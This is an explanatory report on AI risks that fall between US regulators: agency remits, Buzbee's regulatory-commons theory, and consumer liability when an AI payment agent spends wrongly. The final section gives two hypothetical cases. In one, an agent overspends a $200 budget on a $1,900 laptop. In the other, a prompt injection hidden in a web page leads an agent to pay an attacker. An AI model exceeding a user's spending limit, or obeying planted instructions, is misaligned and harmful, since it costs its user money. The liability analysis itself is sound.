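# AI risks that fall between regulators, and who decides them by default

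## Who regulates AI, and what does it mean for a risk to fall between regulators?

The same artificial intelligence (AI) model can be used in a payment, a medical conversation and a laboratory's order for supplies. In the United States, a different public body is responsible for each of these activities, and none of them is responsible for the model itself.

AI in the United States is regulated mostly by agencies that Congress set up for other purposes. Congress has passed no law that gives any agency broad authority over how companies develop or use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. Members have introduced hundreds of bills that mention AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were provisions inside spending or defence acts. A year later, the Service's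 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a federal approach that still rested on voluntary testing, partnerships with industry and the powers agencies already had. States have meanwhile passed AI laws of their own.

An agency can act on AI only within its remit, meaning the matters over which it has legal power. A risk falls between regulators when no single body has clear responsibility for all of it.

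### How an agency gets its power

Congress gives each agency its powers through an organic statute, which sets out what the agency may regulate and the limits of its authority. Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, give the example of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which might have authority over AI in telecommunications but not in health care or finance. An agency can usually make binding rules after publishing a draft and answering public comments. It can also demand documents, decide individual cases, and fine or sue offenders. It can use these powers only within its remit, however serious the harm outside it.

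The statutes define a regulator's remit by product, type of firm or practice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products. As the AI Now Institute, a research group, explains, marketing a drug triggers the FDA's power over it. A company cannot market a drug to doctors without FDA approval, and this control over market entry makes the agency strong. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) regulates a type of firm, national banks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regulates practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive ones in most of the economy.

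General-purpose models fit badly into the regulation of products, firms and conduct. Whether the FDA regulates a product as a medical device depends largely on the use its maker intends, so a developer that sells its model as a general assistant and makes no medical claims may fall outside device law, even if people ask the model about their symptoms. The developer usually isn't a bank, broker or drug company either, so the regulators of those firms often have to reach the model through the firms that use it. The FTC comes closest to covering these models because it can pursue conduct in almost any industry, but a developer can be honest about its model and treat its customers fairly while a stranger uses the model to hurt someone else.

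A new AI statute would not remove the difficulty, because its drafters would have to decide what counts as an AI company. The AI Now Institute points out that Walmart would count if building a system for internal use were enough. Many other firms build no models and instead adapt ones they buy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, E.O. 14110, tried a size threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. This was just above the largest model then in use, so the threshold covered no model on the market. An agency can also learn little from the size of a training run about where people will use the model.

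The Supreme Court has also limited how freely agencies can interpret the statutes they enforce. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), it ended its long-standing practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it settles a question of vast economic and political significance. Both rulings matter for AI because an agency applying a decades-old statute to a chatbot is nearly always interpreting words that Congress wrote with something else in mind. Agencies keep more latitude where Congress has expressly told them to define a term or fill in the details.

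### The bodies that recur

A handful of American bodies come up again and again in disputes over AI:

- The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business conduct in most industries, banks excepted.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and enforces federal rules on consumer loans, accounts and electronic payments.
- The banking regulators are the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which between them supervise the soundness of banks.
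- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees stock and bond markets, brokers and investment advisers.
- The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and most other derivatives.
- The FDA reviews drugs and medical devices, including some software.
- The Department of Commerce controls exports of sensitive technology, and it houses the government's centre for testing AI models.
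- State legislatures pass AI laws where Congress has not, and state attorneys general enforce them alongside older consumer protection laws.

The Commerce Department's testing centre looks most like a dedicated AI regulator, but it cannot compel anyone to do anything. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Most documents call it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tasks as reaching voluntary agreements with developers, helping industry write voluntary standards, and testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

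The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The reporter, Garance Burke, contrasted it with the federal car safety agency, whose researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards.

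### What has changed since the older surveys

Surveys from 2023 and 2024 of what each agency can do about AI are easy to find, but they describe a government that has since changed. In 2020 the first Trump administration asked agencies to list the statutes under which they could regulate AI, and only the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) answered in detail. *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* (Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) attempted some of this work. It reviewed the powers of the White House, the labour and education departments, and the housing and financial regulators, and made more than 80 recommendations. Agencies were then keen to assert their authority over AI. In April 2023 the CFPB, the FTC, the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission jointly declared that existing law applied to automated systems as to anything else. Ten agencies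 made a similar pledge a year later.

Much of this has since been rescinded or withdrawn. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's order, which had placed more than 100 requirements on federal agencies, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists among them a 2022 circular on the notices lenders must give people they refuse credit because of a complex algorithm. Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from statute, and the bureau said the withdrawals were not necessarily final. But lenders have lost the clearest statement of how the bureau would apply the duty to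 AI.

In April 2026, the banking regulators replaced their guidance, some of it dating from 2011, on how banks should check the mathematical models they rely on. The new guidance, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), does not cover generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI, which takes actions. The OCC called both "novel and rapidly evolving".

The FTC's earlier AI cases largely concerned companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes. In July 2026 the FTC turned to a different target, proposing to use Section 5 against AI companies that steer their systems' answers towards undisclosed ends, including ideological ones, instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the legal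 theory. The FTC also said that federal law overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act, a claim that is part of the wider dispute over preemption.

Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues surveyed most of the underlying statutes. Their survey is still a fair guide to which law covers which activity, but it is poor at predicting what an agency is likely to do. Their proposals also warrant caution because they did not assess how these would fare in litigation, and they published before the *Loper Bright* ruling.

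### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The United Kingdom also leaves AI largely to its existing regulators, each within its own field, and the Congressional Research Service groups it with the United States as a country that has moved cautiously. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models with far more money than CAISI has, but it does not license them. The European Union (EU) passed a broad statute, the AI Act, which sorts AI systems into categories of risk, with heavier duties for the riskier ones, and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. The Act adds to older EU law on data protection, medical devices and finance, so a European bank may have to satisfy both. EU law therefore has specific rules for general-purpose models, while American federal law does not. Those rules do not settle which authority should take the lead when one model causes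 harm in a field that already has a regulator.

### Four situations that look alike

An agency may do nothing because it lacks the power to act, expects another agency to act, or has decided against acting, and these look the same from the outside. People often call all three a "gap," and sometimes also use the word when the problem is too many regulators.

Sometimes no body has the power to act on a risk. For example, no federal agency has a general power to make developers submit their models for testing before release. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to give the government up to 30 days' early access. Under one clause, that part of the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. The administration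 had briefly considered a licensing regime, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

In other cases, several bodies each have part of the power to regulate a risk, but there is no lead regulator, the body that people generally see as responsible. For example, when someone uses a general chatbot as a therapist, the FDA can regulate medical devices, the FTC can pursue deceptive claims, and state boards can license human therapists. The legal scholar William Buzbee calls this kind of harm a regulatory commons, and he argues that sharing power weakens each body's reasons to act.

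Forbearance, by contrast, is when a regulator has the power to act and chooses not to. The banking regulators' decision to leave generative and agentic AI out of their 2026 guidance is a mild example. They can still act against unsafe practices at any bank, whatever software is involved, and KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that they plan to ask the industry for information about these systems. Some apparent forbearance is due to a shortage of staff, since agencies struggle to match technology companies' salaries, as Sharma and Rozenshtein point out.

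Several bodies may also act at once. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its Claude models. The Defense Department had already used a procurement statute to order the company's products removed from Defense Department systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) covers both actions and the lawsuits over the Defense Department's order.

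These situations call for different remedies. If no regulator has the power to act, only a legislature can grant it. If the power is split among agencies, a new law may be unnecessary as long as they can agree on who leads. An agency that has the power but chooses not to use it needs a reason to change its mind. When several bodies act together, the usual complaint comes from the company, which cannot tell whose demands to meet first.

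The lines between the four situations are less firm than they sound, because nobody can be sure how far a statute reaches until an agency tries to use it. A risk can seem to belong to no regulator until an agency reads an old statute broadly. Commerce based its June order partly on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as Mayer Brown (2026) reports. That section concerns emerging technologies and does not mention chatbots. The government did not publish the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) relies on the company's description of it. A release can also be in two situations at once, as when no agency can require a safety test but Commerce claims power over which foreigners may use the model.

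### Six cases

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of its own publications, has twelve categories, including biology, defence, elections, finance and health care, which gives a rough idea of how widely the subject is spread. The six cases in the table come from across that range. The middle column lists American bodies that could claim part of each case, whether or not they have acted. Four bodies in the table are new to this report. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) oversees campaign finance. Under the June 2026 order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and it shares the job of designing the early-access scheme with the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security. In several rows, the unclaimed part arises where a general model starts to serve a specialised purpose.

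| The risk | Bodies with a partial claim | The piece nobody clearly holds |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent, a system that buys or pays for a user without approval of each step, spends money wrongly | CFPB, FTC, banking regulators, state attorneys general | Whether a payment that the agent chose counts as one the user authorised |
| AI agents distort a market by their trading, or many banks depend on one AI supplier | SEC, CFTC, banking regulators | Harm that no trader intended, and the combined danger when many firms rely on one model |
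| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Commerce, including CAISSI; HHS; Department of Homeland Security | The model's advice, before anyone orders material or starts laboratory work |
| A chatbot acts as a therapist or companion | FDA, FTC, state licensing boards, state attorneys general | A general chatbot that its developer does not sell as treatment and that users rely on as if it were |
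| A developer releases a highly capable model | Commerce, NSA, Treasury, Department of Homeland Security, state legislatures | The judgement, before release, that the model is safe enough |
| People use AI to make sexual images of others without consent, or deceptive political ads | For images: FTC, prosecutors, state legislatures. For ads: FEC, FCC, state legislatures | For images, the tool that makes them, as distinct from the person who posts them. For ads, invented scenes in ads that run online |

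## Why might shared responsibility lead to inaction?

When people rely on a chatbot for therapy, at least four kinds of public body could act. In *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), Buzbee argued that a problem tends to get less attention when more officials have the power to deal with it, even if the public widely recognises the problem.

Buzbee was writing about American regulation in general, though his examples are mostly environmental and include urban sprawl, fish farming and climate change. Many economists who study politics assume that governments tend to regulate too much, and a good deal of legal doctrine rests on the same assumption. Buzbee wanted to correct this imbalance by explaining why legislators and agencies also leave familiar problems alone.

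### The opportunity to regulate as a shared resource

The theory borrows from the "tragedy of the commons", which the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture keeps all the profit but shares the damage to the grass with every other herder. Each herder therefore keeps adding cows, and the pasture fails. Later writers applied the idea to fisheries, groundwater and clean air, focusing mostly on the resource and the people using it up.

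Buzbee applied the tragedy of the commons to regulators. In his version, the shared resource is the opportunity to regulate, rather than the water, land or people that regulation would protect. Several bodies could use that opportunity, but none owns it. The analogy is loose, because herders ruin a pasture by overusing it, while regulators waste their opportunity by neglecting it. But the incentives are similar, because a regulator that acts uses its own staff time and faces the political trouble alone while sharing the credit, much as a herder keeps the profit from grazing while others share the damage.

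Having many regulators is not enough to produce this result. There must also be a jurisdictional mismatch, meaning a poor fit between a harm's causes or effects and the boundaries of any one regulator's remit. Such a mismatch can arise in at least four ways:

- The harm is larger than any regulator's territory. A town can't control the growth of a metropolitan area, and no country can control the climate.
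- The causes fall within one body's remit and the effects within another's. A state transport department builds the road, and an air quality agency has to deal with the exhaust fumes.
- The harm has many small causes under many different bodies, so that none of them looks responsible for the total.
- Each body covers one aspect of an activity. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates what a fish farm discharges, the Army Corps of Engineers regulates structures in navigable water, and the FDA regulates the drugs given to the fish.

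Most AI risks that fall between regulators resemble the fish farm, because the law divides one model's uses among agencies. Some also resemble climate change, because people in one country can misuse a model released in another.

### Why each regulator waits

Urban sprawl shows how the incentives work. In an American metropolitan area, dozens of towns and counties decide what people may build. The state plans the main roads, the federal government helps pay for them, and the EPA sets limits on air pollution. All of them contribute to sprawl and could help reduce it, but none of them is in charge of it.

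When several regulators share responsibility, blame is hard to assign. A commuter stuck in traffic, for example, has no obvious official to be angry with, and each official can point to decisions that others made. As Buzbee put it, regulators are unlikely to take the blame for an unsatisfactory status quo, so they risk little by doing nothing.

Credit is hard to claim for a similar reason. Suppose one county limits building on its farmland. If the next county allows building, developers may move there, and the first county loses the development without easing its traffic. Even if the policy works, voters may thank the governor. Buzbee saw this as a serious drawback for ambitious officials, who will look for problems they can get credit for solving.

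Shared responsibility can lead to inaction because everyone involved needs information that is hard to get. People who want action must first find out which body has which powers. Some will write to the county, some to the state and some to Congress, so each office receives only a few letters and officials there conclude that the problem is minor. Regulators must work out how far their own powers reach and what the others intend to do before they can tell whether a rule would work. A company that opposes regulation has an easier task, since it only has to persuade each body that the matter belongs to someone else.

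Buzbee also drew on behavioural economics, which has found that people tend to prefer existing arrangements and to feel losses more sharply than equal gains. An official who issues a rule that goes wrong has visibly caused a loss, a risk the official can avoid by leaving things alone. This bias affects every regulator, but it matters more when the reward for acting is already small and uncertain.

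Buzbee expected long periods of inattention, interrupted by occasional and sometimes strict rules after an event that the public sees as a crisis. He thought this reconciled his theory with the complaint about overregulation, since the same problem could be neglected at one time and overregulated at another.

### An illustration with numbers

The following calculation, which is not Buzbee's, uses invented numbers to illustrate the logic. Suppose that acting against a harm uses 4 units of a regulator's money and political capital, and that solving the problem earns credit worth 10 units. Waiting carries no penalty at first. The table shows what happens as the number of regulators and the amount of blame change.

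| Situation | Net return from acting | Net return from waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator receives all the credit | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 | It acts |
| Five regulators expect equal shares of the credit | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0 | All wait |
| Five share the credit, and a scandal brings a single penalty of 6 that they also share | 2 − 4 = −2 | −1.2 | All wait |
| Five share the credit, and a scandal brings each a penalty of 6 for inaction | 2 − 4 = −2 | −6 | All act |
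| Five have powers, but one is the lead regulator and expects 8 of the 10 | 8 − 4 = 4 for the lead | 0 | The lead acts and the others wait |

Two regulators sharing the credit would expect 5 each and might still act, while three would expect about 3.3 each and would wait. If finding out whether it had the power to act reduced each regulator's expected gain by 2, two regulators would also wait, but a lone regulator would still act.

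A scandal changes agencies' behaviour only if each one is blamed separately. When the public is vaguely angry at "the government", the blame is spread over five agencies, and each is still better off waiting. Once each agency faces its own hostile hearing or headline, all five act, and together they spend 20 on a problem that one could have solved for 4. Their rules may also conflict.

The last row shows why Buzbee considered a lead regulator so important. The other four agencies keep all their powers, but the lead regulator now addresses the harm because it can expect most of the credit.

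All of this assumes that a regulator that moves first can't keep the credit. If the first mover could collect the full 10, the same five agencies would race to act. Buzbee and several of his rivals differ mainly on this point, and the right assumption may vary from one problem to the next. An agency probably keeps the credit for winning a well-publicised case against a famous company, but probably not for quietly writing a technical standard for one part of a problem.

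### What the theory leaves out

Buzbee limited his claim in two ways that matter for anyone who wants to test it.

He assumed that markets and the common law, the judge-made law under which people sue for injuries, are not already dealing with the harm. Otherwise, a lack of regulation might not be a gap, because a company that expects to pay for any damage it causes may take enough care without a regulator. But the assumption also means that the theory explains little about who fills a gap while the regulators wait.

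Writing about British regulation, Colin Scott argued in *Analysing Regulatory Space* (2001) that legal authority is only one source of the power to regulate. Information, wealth and organisational capacity also confer power, and public bodies, companies and trade associations all have some of each. For instance, a trade association can bind its members by contract, and a large buyer can write requirements into its supply contracts. Scott concluded that even deregulation can't entirely remove regulation, citing New Zealand, which privatised its telephone company without creating a specialist regulator or the special rules common elsewhere. An official investigation found that the company, Telecom New Zealand, had in effect become the market's regulator. It was the default decider, meaning whoever in practice sets the rule or bears the loss when no regulator has decided.

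Scott's example is consistent with Buzbee, because public inaction and private rule-making can happen together. It shows that counting public rules misses part of what governs an activity. It also raises the question of whose interests the default decider serves, since a dominant telephone company that sets the terms for its competitors has an obvious conflict of interest.

Buzbee also excluded matters that have an established lead regulator, and enforcement by bodies whose jurisdiction is clear. The theory concerns new rules for problems that no body clearly owns. If the FTC sues a company for lying about what its AI can do, the case is not evidence against the theory, because the FTC's authority to pursue false claims is not in doubt. This boundary is reasonable, but it risks circular argument. Once an agency has acted, an observer may easily conclude that it was the lead regulator all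 along and that the theory never applied. A fair test has to identify the lead regulator from evidence that predates the action, such as the wording of the statutes or which office was receiving complaints.

### The value of having several bodies

More than thirty years earlier, the political scientist Martin Landau had defended duplication in government in "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap" (1969). Reformers of his time regarded two agencies doing the same job as plain waste. Landau opened with a flight on which the rudder malfunctioned, but the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. He wrote that an airliner is reliable because it is a very redundant system, and he thought the same principle applied to organisations.

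Landau argued that unreliable parts can make up a reliable whole. If each body misses a given hazard 40% of the time and they work independently, two bodies both miss it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and five all miss it about 1% of the time (0.4 to the fifth power). Landau also warned that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error, in a passage quoted in *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk. An agency that is wrong about a new technology may need a second agency with a different view to discover the mistake.

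The backup that agencies can give each other would be a strong reason to welcome shared responsibility for AI if they worked independently, but often they don't. Agencies that all learn about a model from its developer will share the developer's mistakes. More fundamentally, officials may make less effort when they know that other agencies are also responsible.

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) builds this difference into a formal model. A political superior, such as Congress, chooses how many agencies to assign to a task. The agencies, which may have their own goals, then choose their policies or how much effort to make. According to *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011), a survey of the field, duplication in this model brings policy closer to the superior's wishes when the agencies' goals are far from the superior's. It makes matters worse when the agencies already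 agree with the superior, because each leaves the work to the others. Over repeated rounds, the threat of abolition can push even agencies that disagree with the superior to comply.

A standard problem in game theory, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called the volunteer's dilemma, shows how the surprising finding about friendly agencies can arise. Suppose that every regulator wants a harm dealt with and values that outcome at 10, whoever achieves it, but a regulator that acts loses 4. A regulator on its own will always act. When there are others, each would prefer that somebody else acted. In the balanced outcome, where every regulator is equally likely to act, acting and waiting must be equally good for each of them. Acting yields 6 for certain and waiting yields 10 if anyone else acts, so the chance that all the others wait must be 40%. With two regulators, each acts 60% of the time,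 and the chance that neither acts is 16%, as in the calculation for two independent bodies. With five, each acts only about 20% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is about 32%.

Adding three regulators cuts the chance of failure from 16% to 1% if they behave like aircraft parts, but doubles it to 32% if they behave like Diekmann's volunteers. Diekmann's result holds even if no regulator is lazy, afraid of blame or, as Buzbee's argument requires, confused about who has which powers. It is weaker than Buzbee's argument in one respect, because some regulator still acts about two-thirds of the time. Real agencies can also talk to each other, and a phone call may be enough to settle who goes first.

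### Agencies that grow and agencies that hold back

Buzbee's regulators pass up chances to act. The economist William Niskanen had described officials with the opposite instinct in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He argued that they seek larger budgets because these bring salary, reputation, power and flexibility. Gersen observes that a zealot for the public good also wants more resources, so the motive need not be selfish. On this view, an unclaimed problem attracts agencies, and several with a partial claim would be expected to compete for it.

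Gersen finds that agencies do not seem to seek wider powers systematically, and reports only mixed empirical support for the idea that they try to build empires. Governments also abolish or restructure agencies more often than people assume, so taking on too much is risky for an agency. Agencies do sometimes fight over jurisdiction, however. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes one such court battle between the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the CFTC.

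James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, gave a more careful account in *Bureaucracy* (1989). He thought agency heads care a great deal about autonomy, by which he meant a distinctive task, few rivals and few political constraints. They want to grow only when growth doesn't threaten their autonomy. He advised them to seek tasks that nobody else performs, avoid tasks far from the agency's central mission, and be wary of joint ventures and of work that would create hostile or divided constituencies. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long resisted giving the FBI responsibility for drug enforcement because he feared it would corrupt his agents.

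Wilson's theory and Buzbee's commons theory often both predict that an agency will avoid a task, but for different reasons. Wilson thought an agency would avoid a task because of how the task would affect the agency, even if no other agency could take it on, while Buzbee's explanation is that others could also do it. Wilson also expected agencies to eagerly take up some unclaimed problems if they were uncontroversial and close to the agency's mission, which commons theory on its own does not predict.

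An agency's motives for not acting can be hard to separate, as in an episode that Gersen calls "under-reaching." For many years the FDA denied that it had power over tobacco. It claimed that power in the 1990s, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000. There was no obvious group of other agencies ready to treat nicotine as a drug, so Wilson's explanation, which concerns agency autonomy, fits the FDA's earlier inaction better. A fight with the tobacco industry and its allies in Congress would have seriously threatened the FDA's autonomy.

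The EPA similarly said that it could not regulate greenhouse gases, until it lost *Massachusetts v. EPA* in 2007. This case gives Buzbee more support. One of the agency's arguments was that limiting carbon dioxide from cars would in effect set fuel economy standards, which Congress had assigned to the Department of Transportation. The Court replied that the two duties might overlap but that both agencies could carry them out. The EPA had used another agency's power as a reason for not using its own, as commons theory would predict. But it also served an administration that did not want climate rules, which is a simpler explanation and hard to rule out.

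### Overlap as a way to make agencies compete

Gersen treats shared power as something Congress can design. Congress can give authority to one agency or several, over all of a field or only part of it. Jurisdiction overlaps when more than one agency has power over the same matter, and underlaps when none does. Scholars have studied overlap far more, and Gersen points out that the two are closely related. If a statute is unclear about whether two agencies have authority, it is often unclear about whether either does.

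Congress might even leave the boundary between agencies vague on purpose if it can reward an agency with more jurisdiction. Agencies would then build expertise and assert their authority in the hope of gaining that jurisdiction. Overlap can also protect the public, because an industry that wants to control its regulator must win over several agencies instead of one. Scott makes a similar point about regulatory capture.

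Gersen recognizes that giving several agencies the same task has costs. They may issue conflicting interpretations or rush to be first. Congress may also be unable to tell which agency deserves praise or punishment, so the system of rewards breaks down. Buzbee would say that this is normal. Congress can reduce the confusion by requiring agencies to coordinate, using the tools that Freeman and Rossi (2012) describe.

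The argument that agencies will compete for authority also depends on what they can gain. Gersen wrote before *Loper Bright*, when courts still deferred to agencies on unclear statutes and tended to presume that Congress had given the power of interpretation to a single agency, even where several shared a statute. An agency that established itself as the expert could therefore gain control over what a law meant. Agencies have had less to gain since that ruling. An agency that moves first on AI under an old, unclear statute now takes on the work and the litigation, and a court may still decide the meaning for itself. This makes Buzbee's pessimism more plausible for new technology than it was when he published, at least where agencies must rely on old statutes.

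Overlap between agencies can arise from political compromise rather than design, according to research that Gersen notes. The coalition that passes one law prefers one agency, and a later coalition prefers another, until many agencies share authority over the same field. Before the government reorganised its disaster response, dozens of agencies ran parts of it. The spread of authority over AI looks more like this than like an attempt by Congress to make agencies try harder by competing.

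### How strong the evidence is

None of these theories has passed a decisive test. Ting's is a mathematical model. Buzbee relies largely on examples of problems that had gone unaddressed, which makes it difficult to know how often one agency promptly deals with a problem it shares with others. Shared responsibility is common in American government, so anyone who looks only at gaps will find it behind many of them.

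There is some historical support for the prediction of bursts of regulation after a crisis. Critics blamed scattered regulation for part of the 2008 financial crisis, yet the law Congress passed in response in 2010 kept most of the old bodies and added new ones. One part, the Volcker Rule, restricts banks from trading for their own profit. Five agencies had to write the rule together, and they finished only in December 2013, after a "long and arduous process", in the words of a newspaper headline cited by Weaver (2014). This fits the sequence Buzbee described, of crisis, strict law and overlapping regulators, but it isn't a clean example because banking already had established regulators.

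The evidence for AI is thinner. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, combined a database of world news, Google search data and a hand-made list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025 for AI and nuclear energy. It found that news coverage tended to rise with new capabilities, and regulation with coverage. It also suggests that coverage might have this effect even when it isn't alarming. If so, a rush of AI rules after a scandal would be weaker evidence for Buzbee's argument, because attention alone could explain the timing. The correlation can't show whether alarm is needed, and it depends partly on which events were listed.

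Direct applications of commons theory to AI are hard to find. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes competing private regulatory bodies for the most capable models and draws on *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a book Wilson edited. Wilson classified regulation by who pays and who benefits. Where a few firms would bear the cost of a rule and the benefits would be spread thinly over the public, he expected the firms to organise and the public not to, so action usually needed a scandal or an unusually determined advocate. Much proposed regulation of AI developers fits this description. Wilson's account gives a reason for delay followed by a sudden response, regardless of how many agencies share the problem.

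The theories do come apart on some points that a researcher could check:

- Harms without a lead regulator should wait longer for a binding rule than comparable harms with one. Niskanen would expect agencies to hurry towards unclaimed ground, and Landau would expect several bodies to be likelier than one to catch the problem.
- People who want action should send their complaints to different bodies, so that none sees the whole problem. If Wilson is right, an agency that fears for its autonomy will hold back even when every complaint arrives on its own desk.
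- Opponents of regulation should exploit the division by telling each body that another is better placed to act. An agency that wanted to grow would dispute this, while one that wanted to avoid the work would repeat it.
- After a crisis, several bodies should act at about the same time, with strict rules that duplicate each other on the part of the problem in the news and leave neighbouring parts uncovered. Wilson's theory of costs and benefits also predicts action after a scandal, but gives no reason to expect duplication.

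A policy of deregulation would also produce inaction, even where one body clearly leads. For example, the CFPB withdrew its guidance on lenders' use of algorithms. The bureau writes the rules on the notices that lenders must send, so it did not have to wait for other regulators. Delay in a field with no lead regulator is therefore weak evidence for Buzbee's explanation if the same administration is pulling back just as far where the responsible agency is obvious.

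## Who pays when an AI agent spends money wrongly?

When a payment goes wrong in the United States, the customer, the bank or the merchant bears the loss, depending mainly on whether the customer authorised the payment. Congress wrote the basic rules in the 1970s with people in mind, such as a thief with a stolen card or a relative who borrowed one and spent too much. An AI agent is more like the relative, because the customer gave it access on purpose. But the customer may not learn what it bought until afterwards.

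*Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, compares agents with automatic bill payments. For an automatic payment, the customer sets a fixed rule, such as paying the electricity bill on the 15th. With an agent, the customer might ask for the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old, and the agent chooses the seller, model and price and then pays. The customer agreed to a goal in advance but never saw the purchase.

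### The rules for debit and credit

Regulation E, which the CFPB writes under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumer accounts. It limits a consumer's losses from an "unauthorized" transfer, one that another person initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of learning of it loses at most $50. After that the limit rises to $500. Someone who takes more than 60 days to report a theft shown on a bank statement can lose everything the thief takes after the 60 days.

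Under the exception in the definition that matters most for agents, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card, code or password to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorised to make transfers. The regulation's official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given. The customer is fully liable for what that person spends until the customer notifies the bank.

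The Act also puts the burden of proof on the bank in a dispute over whether the customer authorised a transfer. A bank cannot use a contract to raise the customer's liability for unauthorised transfers above the limits. Nor can it do so because the customer was careless, even if they wrote their PIN on the card.

Regulation Z, which the CFPB writes under the Truth in Lending Act, limits a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Actual authority is what the cardholder permitted, and implied authority is whatever reasonably goes with that permission. Apparent authority arises when the cardholder's behaviour leads a shop to believe that someone may use the card, and it can bind the cardholder to a purchase even if the real permission was narrower. State law determines whether any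 of these exists. The regulation's commentary makes the cardholder liable when a relative or co-worker who was allowed to use the card overspends.

Credit cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a client note from the law firm Goodwin, this gives consumers more room to back out of an agent's purchase, though in practice the merchant then bears the loss rather than the bank.

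Regulation E does not protect business accounts. Commercial payment orders and wire transfers fall under state versions of Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which Goodwin summarises. If the bank and customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to accept the payment even if nobody authorised it.

### A $200 budget and a $1,900 purchase

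Suppose that Dana asks an agent to buy a tablet for no more than $200, and it buys a laptop for $1,900.

If Dana gave the agent her debit card details, Regulation E probably doesn't require her bank to refund any of the $1,900. The payment looks unauthorised at first because the agent had no actual authority to spend that much. But an exception applies because she handed over the card details and had not told her bank that she had withdrawn permission. If the laptop arrives, she has also received a benefit, which is another reason the payment doesn't meet the definition of unauthorised. She can try to return the laptop or ask the company behind the agent for the money.

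If Dana gave the agent a credit card, the $50 limit probably does not help her either, because the commentary makes the cardholder responsible when someone with permission overspends. Her best chance is to dispute the charge, but the dispute is weak if the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered, because the mistake happened between Dana and her agent. If the laptop never arrives, she has an ordinary complaint and should win. She can also withhold the disputed amount while the bank investigates, whereas a debit payment would already have left her account.

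Now suppose the agent did nothing wrong, but a thief stole Dana's bank login from the company that runs the agent and sent himself $1,900. Dana never gave the thief access, so the exception should not apply. If she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, she loses $50 and the bank covers the rest. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500. If the thief had used her credit card number instead, she would lose $50 at most.

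Prompt injection is a harder case that lies between overspending and theft. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads and get the agent to send him the $1,900. Dana's lawyer would argue that the attacker initiated the transfer by fraud. The bank would reply that the attacker never had her password, and that her own agent made the payment with access she had given it. Regulation E's commentary covers a fraudster who obtains the password from the customer, but not one who manipulates software that already has it.

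| What happened | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
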